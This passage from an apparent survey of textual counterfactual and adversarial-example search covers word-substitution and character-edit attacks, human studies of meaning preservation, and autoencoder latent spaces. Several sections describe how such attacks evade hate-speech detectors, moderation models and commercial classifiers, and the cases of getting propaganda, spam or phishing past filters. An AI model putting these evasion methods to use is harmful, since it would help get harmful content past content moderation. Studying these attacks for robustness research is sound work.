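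*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a random start and restores words, but it can revisit decisions, which earlier methods rarely do. In each round, it picks any position that differed from the original at the start, even one it has since restored, and proposes a synonym there. Without querying the classifier, it calculates an acceptance probability from the text's similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have flipped the label before. It queries the classifier only on proposals that pass, which saves queries on unpromising texts while still occasionally accepting a worse text that may lead to a better one.

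All the hard-label methods in the comparison use the same starting procedure, so they have the same success rate, but they differ in how close the final text is to the original. With 400 queries per long film review, each method flipped BERT's label in 87% of cases. LBA changed 4.2% of the words and the next best method changed 14.1%, or about 9 and 30 words in a 215-word review. With 1,000 queries, LBA's share fell only to 3.7%.

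Guo and colleagues also attacked LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, and a version of GPT-4o mini, from 2024. With 50 queries per film-review sentence, LBA changed 20% of the words to fool GPT-4o mini, compared with 32% for the next-best method. At that rate, a 20-word sentence needs four changes, which is far from a minimal explanation.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) combine existing attacks in *OASIS*. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a second attack may succeed where the first fails. They use a genetic algorithm to search the 210 ordered chains of three attacks that can be made from seven hard-label attacks, looking for chains with high success and few changed words. They run this search once, on BERT and film-review sentences, and apply the chosen chain to other models and collections. The three attacks share a budget of 1,000 queries and may change at most 10% of the words.

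On a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the chain succeeded on 41% to 64% of texts, beating the best single attack by 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points. Puzzlingly, a chain of the three individually strongest attacks reached only 49.5% on a collection of questions from Yahoo, less than the 55.8% that the first attack in that chain achieved alone.

The figures for PivotAttack and OASIS cannot be compared directly. An older attack, TextHacker, flipped 93.1% of Qwen2.5's labels for the Yahoo questions in the PivotAttack experiments but only 14.2% in the OASIS experiments, where it had ten times as many queries. Qwen2.5 was not fine-tuned in either case. Limits on similarity and on changed words can evidently affect the success rate more than the number of queries does, and the prompt that turns a language model into a classifier may also affect it.

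### Transfer from other models

A searcher can avoid most queries to the target model by attacking substitute models and then trying the results on the target. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four substitutes. When the target is BERT, they are two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and two older kinds of network. The method repeats the search with several weightings of the four, since nobody knows in advance which substitute resembles the target most. Each round changes more words than the limit allows, up to about 20%, and then undoes the least useful changes until at most 15% of the words are changed.

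The method selects ten of the resulting texts to try on the target. It prefers texts that still fool the substitutes after a few more word changes, because a text that works only with its exact wording is less likely to work on another model.

With these ten tries, SEP-Attack flipped BERT's label for 59% of news items and 99% of long film reviews. The best rival method, with 100 queries, reached 45% on the reviews. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases against Alibaba's commercial sentiment service and 75% against Google's. It also succeeded on 32% to 73% of texts with three language models, Llama 3 8B (2024), Mistral 7B v0.2 (2023) and GPT-3.5 (2022). None of these three models is current, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

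Transfer from a substitute model is a poor way to find counterfactuals, because the closest text that flips the substitute's label may not be the closest for the target, and may not flip the target's label at all. SEP-Attack also favours texts well past the decision boundary. A transferred text could still be a starting point for restoring the original words one at a time.

### Searches built on an explicit distance

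Limiting the share of changed words is a rough way to keep a text close to the original. Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead searches over edit distance, counted in characters. It adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so a text of L characters has 2L + 1 positions. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, emptying a filled one deletes a character, and replacing one character with another is a substitution. Changing a single position can therefore produce every text at distance 1.

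The film phrase "a good film with a slow start" has 29 characters and therefore 59 positions. With 26 letters, the space and the empty symbol, there are up to 1,652 ways to make one edit. To avoid trying them all, Charmer first tests each position by putting a space there, or by emptying it if it already holds one, and keeps the positions where this raises the loss most. It then tries every character at those positions and accepts the edit with the highest loss. If it keeps three positions, one edit takes about 140 queries. Charmer tests all the positions again after each edit, so it can account for how edits affect one another.

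On news items, Charmer flipped BERT's label in 98.5% of cases with an average of 3.7 character edits. TextFooler succeeded in 79% of cases with an average of 53. Counting character edits puts TextFooler at a disadvantage, since replacing one word can take ten edits. An earlier greedy character-level attack is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 90% of cases with an average of 6.3 edits. Charmer's average is an upper limit on the true minimum, because greedy search can miss a shorter combination. Its misspellings are also poor explanations, no matter how close they are to the original text.

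A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can in principle guarantee the minimum. It keeps a list of partly edited texts and always continues with the one that has the lowest value of

g(x′) + w · h(x′)

Weighted A* next expands the text with the lowest g + w × h, where g is the total distance of the edits so far and h estimates the distance of those still needed. If h is never too high, then with w = 1 the first text that reaches the goal has the smallest total distance. A larger w gives the estimate more influence, so the search usually examines fewer texts, but the total distance can be up to w times the minimum. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2022) applies weighted A* to counterfactuals and lets the user choose the distance.

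The estimate is difficult to make because nobody knows how many edits still separate a text from a different label. The only estimate that is certain never to be too high is 1 for every text with the wrong label. With w = 1, this estimate makes A* try all the texts with one edit before any with two, like exhaustive search. The classifier's probability gives a more useful estimate, but it may be too high, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

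The search can also start from a text that already has the desired label and move towards the original. The remaining distance is easy to compute because both texts are known. Starting from "a dull comedy with a weak plot", which is four word edits away from the film phrase, a search can restore "film", "slow" and "start" to reach "a dull film with a slow start". It returns this version because restoring "good" as well would make the label positive. Like the hard-label methods, this search depends on its starting point. If the starting text is negative only because of its plot, the search may return a text that still complains about the plot, even though changing "good" would have been enough.

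## Whether substituted texts keep their meaning

A search's success rate measures how often it changes the classifier's label, but a changed label is an error only if the old label is still correct for the new text. If an attack changes the labels of 90 texts and readers would also label 30 of them differently after the edit, it has found only 60 errors.

Researchers who propose word-substitution attacks generally claim that their substitutions rarely change a text's meaning. Jin and colleagues, for example, say that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Researchers test these claims by running a grammar checker or by asking people to rate how well the new text keeps the original meaning, label the new text, or identify which texts a program has altered.

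A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" alters the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but could change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Having people relabel the text is the most useful test for counterfactuals, because it shows whether the human label changed along with the classifier's.

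### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on film and Yelp reviews. They randomly picked 100 altered texts for each attack on each set of reviews. Ten paid workers per text rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would probably also call the altered review negative.

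People's judgments of whether a substitution preserves meaning depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words. People can also misunderstand a question about meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. In a trial run, many said it did for "good" and "bad". The researchers then added a note explaining that the two words should mean the same, not just fit the same context.

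In the main study, Hauser and colleagues collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT. Five workers saw each substitution highlighted in context and rated it from 1 to 7. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-ATTACK's and 3% of BAE's.

An altered text usually contains several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them are acceptable. They estimate the share of valid texts as

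P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · q^i

where p(i) is the share of successful texts with i substitutions and q is the share of acceptable substitutions. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all lengths, about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts are valid and about 1% of BAE's. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96 to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

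The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. If acceptable ones tend to occur together, for example because some texts contain many words with good synonyms, more texts are valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues expect the opposite error, since a reader who accepts each change by itself may still object to all of them together. They didn't have people rate whole texts, so the estimate of 96 to 99% is much less certain than the ratings of single words.

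### What readers notice

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. By their count, the papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE and BERT-ATTACK had each used only two or three human evaluators. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant read five original and five altered reviews in random order, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it.

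Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. People also mislabel unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors on altered texts. The results vary widely between attacks, as this selection shows. CLARE is another attack that uses a masked language model.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct human label | Suspected of alteration |
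|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet sememes | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| None (original texts) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

People did little better than chance on the texts from BAE and CLARE, since guessing between two labels would be right half the time. Either many of these reviews had switched between praise and criticism, or many had become too unclear to judge. Only the reviews that had clearly switched could serve as counterfactuals.

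TextFooler's result seems hard to reconcile with the estimate that only 4% of its successful texts are valid, but the two studies used different texts and measured different things. A review can lose much of its detail and remain clearly negative, so its sentiment label often stays correct after changes that a careful reader would reject. A label that depends on details, such as whether a factual claim is true, is probably less likely to stay correct.

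The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the correct label, so making few edits evidently does not guarantee that the human label stays the same. Texts with more changes were less clear and aroused more suspicion.

Participants suspected 60.3% of altered texts. When they knew how many words had changed, they identified 52% of those words. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear and 26% of those they found very clear. They were less suspicious when they noticed grammatical errors, perhaps because they expected people to make mistakes in reviews.

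*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) provides more favourable evidence. People classified original and altered texts about equally well and gave them similar scores for writing quality. The study rates at least 20% of its altered texts as "very high quality", though others contained errors such as "isis filming" for "isis shooting".

People also find it difficult to fool a classifier by swapping words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that 34.7% of the texts people altered contained more grammatical errors than the originals, compared with 22.4% for the particle swarm with sememes. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that people's texts are no better than automatic ones when they must keep the original sentiment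 and be grammatical and natural. Part of the problem is therefore that many sentences have few words anyone could replace without changing something else.

### Stricter rules

To match human judgement, Morris and colleagues also asked workers to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, then set the thresholds at the similarity where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. For words, this was a cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they tested. For passages, it was 0.98. They also added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which had found more errors after the changes than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's.

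The stricter rules improved the ratings, but TextFooler's success rate against BERT collapsed.

| | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original rules | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter rules | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original rules | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

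Removing the threshold for words had the largest effect, raising the success rate to between 53% and 87% across five collections. Removing the threshold for passages raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

One reason the grammar checker made so little difference, according to Chiang and Lee, is that it misses many errors. They took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. An attack that passes this check can therefore still produce many ungrammatical texts.

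The strict threshold for words makes such errors more likely, because a word is often closer to its own other forms than to its synonyms in the counter-fitted space. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often just changes the form of a verb. The resulting texts may be clumsy, but some still reveal classifier errors. In one example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label from negative to positive, although the new sentence still advises against watching.

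Word similarity is also poor at recognising the right sense of a word. Chiang and Lee measured how well it separates synonyms for the right sense from synonyms for a different sense. It scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It did much better on antonyms, scoring 0.98, because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. A higher threshold therefore removes the most obvious reversals of meaning, but some of the remaining words will not be true synonyms.

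Hauser and colleagues showed that TextFooler succeeds much less often when it compares every version of a text with the original instead of the version just before it. At the same thresholds, this change cut its success rate from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rate fell to 7.5% on news items and 11.1% on Yelp reviews. Hauser and colleagues consider the thresholds of Morris and colleagues too strict, because workers accepted many substitutions with lower scores.

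No threshold removes only the invalid texts. Suppose that with a loose threshold, a search flips the labels of 90 texts out of 100, and 30% of those 90 are valid. With a strict threshold it flips 20, and 90% of those are valid. The loose threshold yields 27 valid texts and the strict one 18. Someone who can check every result by hand may prefer the loose threshold, but someone who wants to measure a classifier's robustness automatically would be badly misled by the 63 invalid texts.

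A better search recovers little of the success lost to strict rules. Under these rules, Morris and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of film-review sentences with about 4,430 queries per text, while a greedy search succeeded on 10.6% with 27. The permitted replacements apparently produce few texts that change the label.

Loose substitution rules can also produce poor training data. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts from 9,595 film-review sentences, and the stricter version produced 825. Adding the larger set to BERT's training data lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding the smaller set raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

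### Recent tests

These studies examined attacks from 2018 to 2021 on BERT and similar classifiers, but newer work reports some of the same faults. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on language models that review scientific papers. In one example sentence, TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", and BERT-ATTACK changed "implicit" to "explicit".

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of an attack that replaces or removes words. Only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The paper attributes many of the changed meanings to the masked language model that proposed the replacements, and much of the nonsense to the removal of words. This was the worst result among several competing teams, so it is not typical of attacks in 2025. The test was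 also unusually hard, because the texts were factual claims and 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks.

Evaluations of new attacks are still often small or automated. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people judged labels, meaning and naturalness. Guo and colleagues used a language model to assess texts from LBA, their 2026 hard-label attack, and found that these texts preserved meaning better than those from rival methods.

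A language model is only a rough substitute for human readers. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated HateBench, a 2025 test of hate-speech detectors on texts written by language models. They used GPT-5-mini to label texts as hateful, harmless or a refusal to answer, and its labels agreed with people's on 87.6% of 900 texts.

Becker and colleagues ran two versions of TextFooler on 120 hateful texts, the ordinary one and one that may not change words for identity groups, such as a religion or nationality. The targets were Google's Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation and the open model TweetHate. The researchers also checked by hand whether ten altered texts for each combination were still as hateful towards the same group.

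| Detector | Success, ordinary | Success, restricted | Equally hateful, ordinary | Equally hateful, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 85.7% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| omni-moderation | 99.1% | 82.5% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 91.7% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across these texts and two other samples of 120, the restriction lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points on average and required a third more queries. Multiplying each success rate by the share of texts that stayed equally hateful gives a rough estimate of how often the attack succeeded without weakening the hate. Under the restriction, this estimate rises from 77% to 86% for Perspective and from 69% to 83% for omni-moderation, but falls from 88% to 83% for TweetHate. Each share comes from only ten texts, so the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a stricter rule can produce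 more valid texts even when it lowers the reported success rate.

The restriction hindered the search far less than the thresholds of Morris and colleagues did, probably because it protects only a few words essential to the label. The thresholds rule out most replacements for every word.

The choice of rules can also change which detector looks more robust. On the same 120 texts, ordinary TextFooler succeeded 97.4% of the time against OpenAI's older moderation model, slightly less than against the new one. The restricted version succeeded 95.5% of the time against the old model and 82.5% against the new one. Becker and colleagues suggest that ordinary TextFooler often succeeded against the new model by changing the words for the targeted group. The resulting text may no longer express hatred of that group, in which case the detector classified it correctly.

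Some of the original HateBench successes needed no attack. The researchers selected the texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's older model than they later used to judge success, so six of the 120 texts already counted as harmless before the attack. On a new random sample, success rates against OpenAI's moderation and TweetHate were about 6 percentage points lower on average.

### When fooling the filter is enough

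An attacker may not care whether a text is elegant or looks genuine. Przybyła and colleagues describe a filter that blocks a propagandist's false report of "radioactive dust approaching". Changing "approaching" to "coming" may get the report through, and a clumsier synonym would also do if readers still understood the warning. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. Their readers know the text was altered to avoid detection and don't mind, provided they can still follow it.

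A substituted text does not have to keep its exact meaning if the attacker's purpose does not depend on the words that change. A spam message may only need to deliver a link, so the sentences around it can be nonsense. An inexact meaning is also acceptable if only software will read the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that people should evaluate attacks, but they make an exception for this case.

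This defence fails when the text has to persuade or hurt someone. A phishing email in strange English may pass the filter but deceive nobody, and an insult that no longer names its target doesn't serve its purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an altered fake news item that a detector accepted but few readers would believe, because it refers to "Donald Hobo". The defence also fails for garbled counterfactuals, since readers cannot use an explanation they don't understand.

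## Autoencoders that map text to vectors and back

With an autoencoder, a search can rephrase a whole sentence at once instead of replacing single words. The encoder turns a text into a vector, and the decoder turns a vector back into text. The search can move the vector a little and decode the result, so it needs no table of permitted replacements.

Latent-space search requires every text to have a vector that decodes back to it, or the search starts from the wrong text. The vectors around and between those of real texts must also decode to plausible language. Finally, nearby vectors must decode to similar texts, or even a short step could produce an unrelated one.

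### Training on reconstruction alone

A plain autoencoder minimises only the reconstruction loss

L_rec = −log p(x | E(x))

where E(x) is the vector that the encoder assigns to the text x, and p is the probability that the decoder gives to a text. The decoder is usually a language model that predicts each token from the vector and the tokens before it.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, examined what lies between the vectors of two sentences. They decoded points on the straight line

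z(t) = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂

as t rose from 0 to 1. On the way from "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to "horses are my favorite animal", a plain autoencoder produced "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal". Reconstruction training covers only the vectors of real texts, so it does nothing to make the points between them decode to English.

An autoencoder doesn't have to put similar texts near each other either, as Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) showed in *Educating Text Autoencoders*. They take a fixed set of vectors and ask which text should get which vector. They assume that the encoder can represent any pairing, and that the decoder can represent any probabilities that don't change too fast from one vector to the next. Under these assumptions, every pairing can reach the same reconstruction loss. If two texts swap vectors, a decoder that also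 swaps its outputs does just as well, so "a good film" could sit next to a sentence about train times without raising the loss.

Real encoders learn some pairings of texts and vectors more easily than others, so the pairings need not be random. But in an experiment by Shen and colleagues with 500 strings of 0s and 1s from five clusters, the autoencoder reconstructed every string perfectly and still mixed the clusters together in its latent space.

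### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assigns each text a region instead of a point. For every coordinate i of the latent space, the encoder outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. Training draws a random vector z from this Gaussian distribution, written q(z | x), and minimises

L = E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the average reconstruction loss over the random draws. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the text's Gaussian is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

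KL = ½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

The penalty adds 3.8 to the loss for a coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, 0.8 for one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and nothing for one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without it, the encoder could shrink each region almost to a point. The penalty keeps the regions wide and close to the origin, so they cover the space with few gaps, and the decoder has to produce sensible text almost everywhere in that space.

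Bowman and colleagues built such a model for sentences. One path through its latent space led from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn". Every sentence along the path is grammatical. But this test was easier than the one with the groceries, because the path joined two random points in the space rather than the vectors of two given sentences.

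The model was also poor at reproducing its input. It turned "We looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words but a different meaning. Bowman and colleagues found that the vectors mostly capture sentence length and parts of speech, and that sentences with similar structure and opposite sentiment can lie close together. This closeness would help a search for counterfactuals if the decoder didn't also change the topic of the sentence.

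### Posterior collapse

The penalty is zero if the encoder maps every text to the standard Gaussian, but then the vector carries no information about the text. Text models easily end up in this state because the decoder can predict the next word fairly well from the words before it. Early in training the vector is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to predict words without it. The encoder then receives almost no gradient from the reconstruction loss, and the penalty pushes all its outputs towards the standard Gaussian.

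This failure is called posterior collapse because "posterior" is the statistical name for q. A collapsed model can still generate fluent sentences, but changing the vector doesn't affect them, so searching the latent space can't find counterfactuals.

Bowman and colleagues saw collapse in most training runs and proposed two ways to prevent it. One is to raise the weight of the penalty gradually from 0 to 1, so that the encoder learns to store information in the vector while the penalty is still small. The other, word dropout, replaces some of the preceding words with an "unknown word" marker during training, which forces the decoder to rely more on the vector.

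The fixes helped only a little. On a standard collection of English sentences, the average penalty was 2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The average penalty is an upper limit on the information in the vector, and 2 nats can distinguish only about seven equally likely sentences. Hiding all the preceding words raised the penalty to 15 nats, enough to distinguish about three million, but made the output less fluent. One model trained this way wrote "i was noticed that she was holding the in in of the".

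Another option is to keep the weight of the penalty below 1 permanently. Shen and colleagues measured reconstruction with BLEU, which compares short word sequences in two texts and is 1 for identical texts. With a weight of 1, their VAE scored close to 0 on restaurant reviews, and they settled on a weight of 0.15. KL clipping instead sets a floor for each coordinate's penalty, and reducing the penalty below that floor does not lower the loss any further.

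Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that collapse is more than a failure of optimisation. In their analysis, it begins abruptly when the variance of the decoder's output exceeds a threshold that depends on the data. The threshold doesn't carry over directly to text decoders, which choose among tokens and have no such variance. Researchers are still proposing remedies, including *λ-VAE* (2026).

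### The adversarially regularised autoencoder

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, return to one vector per text and regularise all the vectors together. Their model, ARAE, minimises

L_rec + λ · W(P_enc, P_gen)

P_enc is the distribution of the encoder's vectors for real texts. P_gen is the distribution of vectors from a generator, a small network g that turns Gaussian noise s into vectors. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution have to move to form the other. A further network, the critic f, estimates this distance. Training repeats three steps:

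1. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss.
2. Adjust the critic to raise the average of f(E(x)) minus the average of f(g(s)), so that it separates the encoder's vectors from the generator's.
3. Adjust the encoder and generator to lower the same difference, so that the critic can no longer separate them.

The generator is a small network with simple input, so matching the encoder's vectors to its output keeps them in a fairly regular shape. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues replaced the generator with a fixed Gaussian, the model kept generating the same sentences.

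"Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" tests its model, ARAE, by swapping words in a sentence, encoding the jumbled version and measuring the loss for the original. A plain autoencoder had the lower loss with no swaps (1.06 against 2.19), but ARAE had the lower loss with four swaps (7.47 against 9.97). ARAE turned "A woman sunglasses wearing" back into "A woman wearing sunglasses". However, it turned a jumbled version of "Pets galloping down the street" into "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which is fluent but changes the verb and adds a ravine.

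The evidence on whether ARAE keeps similar sentences together is mixed. Zhao, Kim and colleagues found that ARAE gave sentences within five word edits of each other more similar vectors than a plain autoencoder did. Shen and colleagues took each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance and found that less than 1% of them were also among its nearest neighbours in ARAE's latent space. Both findings can be true if ARAE gives unrelated sentences equally similar vectors. Zhao, Dua and Singh built their latent-space search on ARAE, adding a network that maps its vectors to a 100-dimensional Gaussian space.

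### Reconstructing damaged text

Shen and colleagues' own remedy is to delete each word with some probability before encoding, usually 30%, and train the decoder to restore the full text:

L_rec = −log p(x | E(x̃))

Here x̃ is the damaged text. They also train a critic-like network that pulls the vectors towards a Gaussian.

The film phrase shows why this helps. Deleting one adjective turns both "a good film with a slow start" and "a bad film with a slow start" into "a film with a slow start". The encoder gives this shorter text a single vector, and the decoder must be able to produce either original from it. That is easier if both originals have vectors nearby, because the decoder's probabilities can't change abruptly over a short distance. Shen and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two pairs of similar texts, that the loss is lowest when similar texts have neighbouring vectors.

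The method treats texts as similar when they share many words, so it brings "bad" as close to "good" as it brings "fine", which helps a search for counterfactuals. In the nearest-neighbour test, the denoising model found 1.5 to 2 times as many counterfactuals as the same autoencoder without deletions.

The two models also interpolate differently. This table shows the sentences each produced between "fried dumplings are a must" and "the fried dumplings are a must if you ever visit this place".

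| Training | Step | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Without deletions | 1 | fried dumplings are a must |
| Without deletions | 2 | the dumplings are a must if you worst |
| Without deletions | 3 | the fried dumplings are a must if you ever this place |
| With deletions | 1 | fried dumplings are a must visit |
| With deletions | 2 | fried dumplings are a must in this place |
| With deletions | 3 | the fried dumplings are a must we ever visit this |

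The denoising model's path is more gradual, but its last step is still ungrammatical.

Shen and colleagues also looked for a direction that reverses sentiment. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and took the difference, v. Moving the vector of "i really love the authentic food and will come back again" by v inserted one word, so the sentence ended "will never come back again". Across the test set, longer steps changed the sentiment more often but preserved less of the original sentence.

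| Step length | Sentiment changed | BLEU with the original |
|---|---|---|
| v | 36% | 0.41 |
| 1.5v | 74% | 0.18 |
| 2v | 92% | 0.07 |

### Reconstruction and length

The restaurant reviews were sentences of fewer than 16 words, and Zhao, Kim and colleagues also tested ARAE only on short sentences. Bowman and colleagues noted that their reconstructions became less faithful as sentences grew longer. Newer autoencoders can reproduce texts of several hundred words.

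Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, convert a small language model into an autoencoder called LLMAE. They append 256 tokens to the text and take the vectors at those positions about two thirds of the way up the network. The layers below that point serve as the encoder and those above it as the decoder, which receives the original text only through these vectors. The version based on Qwen2.5-0.5B exactly reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words. The rates on two other collections were 93% and 82%. ICAE, an earlier autoencoder with 15 times as many parameters, exactly reproduced 13% of the news texts.

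The best number of vectors depends on the length of the text. The table gives BLEU scores for an early training stage of a version based on Gemma 3.

| Vectors | Up to 1,000 characters | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 3,000–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 64 vectors, the model substituted wrong words throughout. With 1,024, it often added filler after the end of a short text, which would be a serious fault for a phrase about a film.

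Despite the poor scores for 64 vectors, that many can be enough to reconstruct text accurately. When Pathak and colleagues trained a separate network to compress the Qwen version's 256 vectors to 64, BLEU fell only from 0.999 to 0.978. Training that version with 64 vectors from the start gave a BLEU of 0.397.

Even one vector can hold a long text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) worked without an encoder, adjusting a separate input vector for each text until an unchanged language model could predict the text's tokens from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens at an accuracy above 99%. It also worked for hundreds of randomly chosen words, so the text doesn't need an overall meaning. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that models lose some of their abilities when they work from such vectors, which suggests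 that the vectors don't represent meaning in the usual way.

### Accurate but not smooth

Much of the recent work on text autoencoders is for latent diffusion, which generates text by starting with random vectors, removing the noise step by step and decoding the result. The generated vectors always differ slightly from those the encoder produces for real text, so the decoder has to handle these differences, as it also must in a search for counterfactuals.

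Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that nearby vectors decode to plausible or related text. In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) compressed 512 tokens into 16 vectors and recovered all of them. But when they trained an autoencoder only on reconstruction, vectors between two encodings quickly decoded to implausible text. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) stored four tokens in ten numbers with over 99.9% accuracy, but found that a tiny change to those numbers could produce completely unrelated tokens.

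Both groups solved much of the problem by damaging the data during training. Meshchaninov and colleagues hid 30% of the token representations or added noise to them, and set some of the latent coordinates to zero. Shao and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and 15% of the latent coordinates, and added a VAE penalty with KL clipping and a weight of only 0.001. They also lengthened each vector from ten numbers to 128. Accuracy then stayed above 99.9% even with substantial random noise. But each of their vectors covers only four tokens, so changing one vector can't rearrange a whole sentence.

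Training the autoencoder together with the diffusion model also helps. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model Jointly With the Latent Space* (2026) measured the perplexity of texts decoded from points on the lines between the vectors of 100 pairs of real texts. Joint training reduced the highest perplexity to about a third of its value when the diffusion model did not influence the encoder.

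A search needs more than tolerance to noise. If the text stays the same when the vector moves a little, the search has to move further, and the text may then change abruptly or become incoherent. LLMAE tolerates moderate noise well, but a vector halfway between those of two texts often decodes to a mixture of their phrases. Pathak and colleagues found "a tired golden cat" between a text about a tabby cat and one about a golden retriever. They also found a call to expand protected bike lanes because "safer roads slow emergency injuries" between an argument for expanding the lanes and one for removing them.

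## Searching the vector space and decoding the result

With an autoencoder, a search can measure the distance between two vectors instead of two texts. Zhao, Dua and Singh used this to look for what they call natural adversarial examples, which fool a classifier but still read like ordinary language. The best one solves

minimise ‖z − z′‖ over all z, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Here z′ is the vector of the original text x, and G(z) is the text that the vector z decodes to. The formula resembles the one for counterfactuals, except that it measures distance between vectors. It also leaves out the human label, so a solution may be a counterfactual instead of an error.

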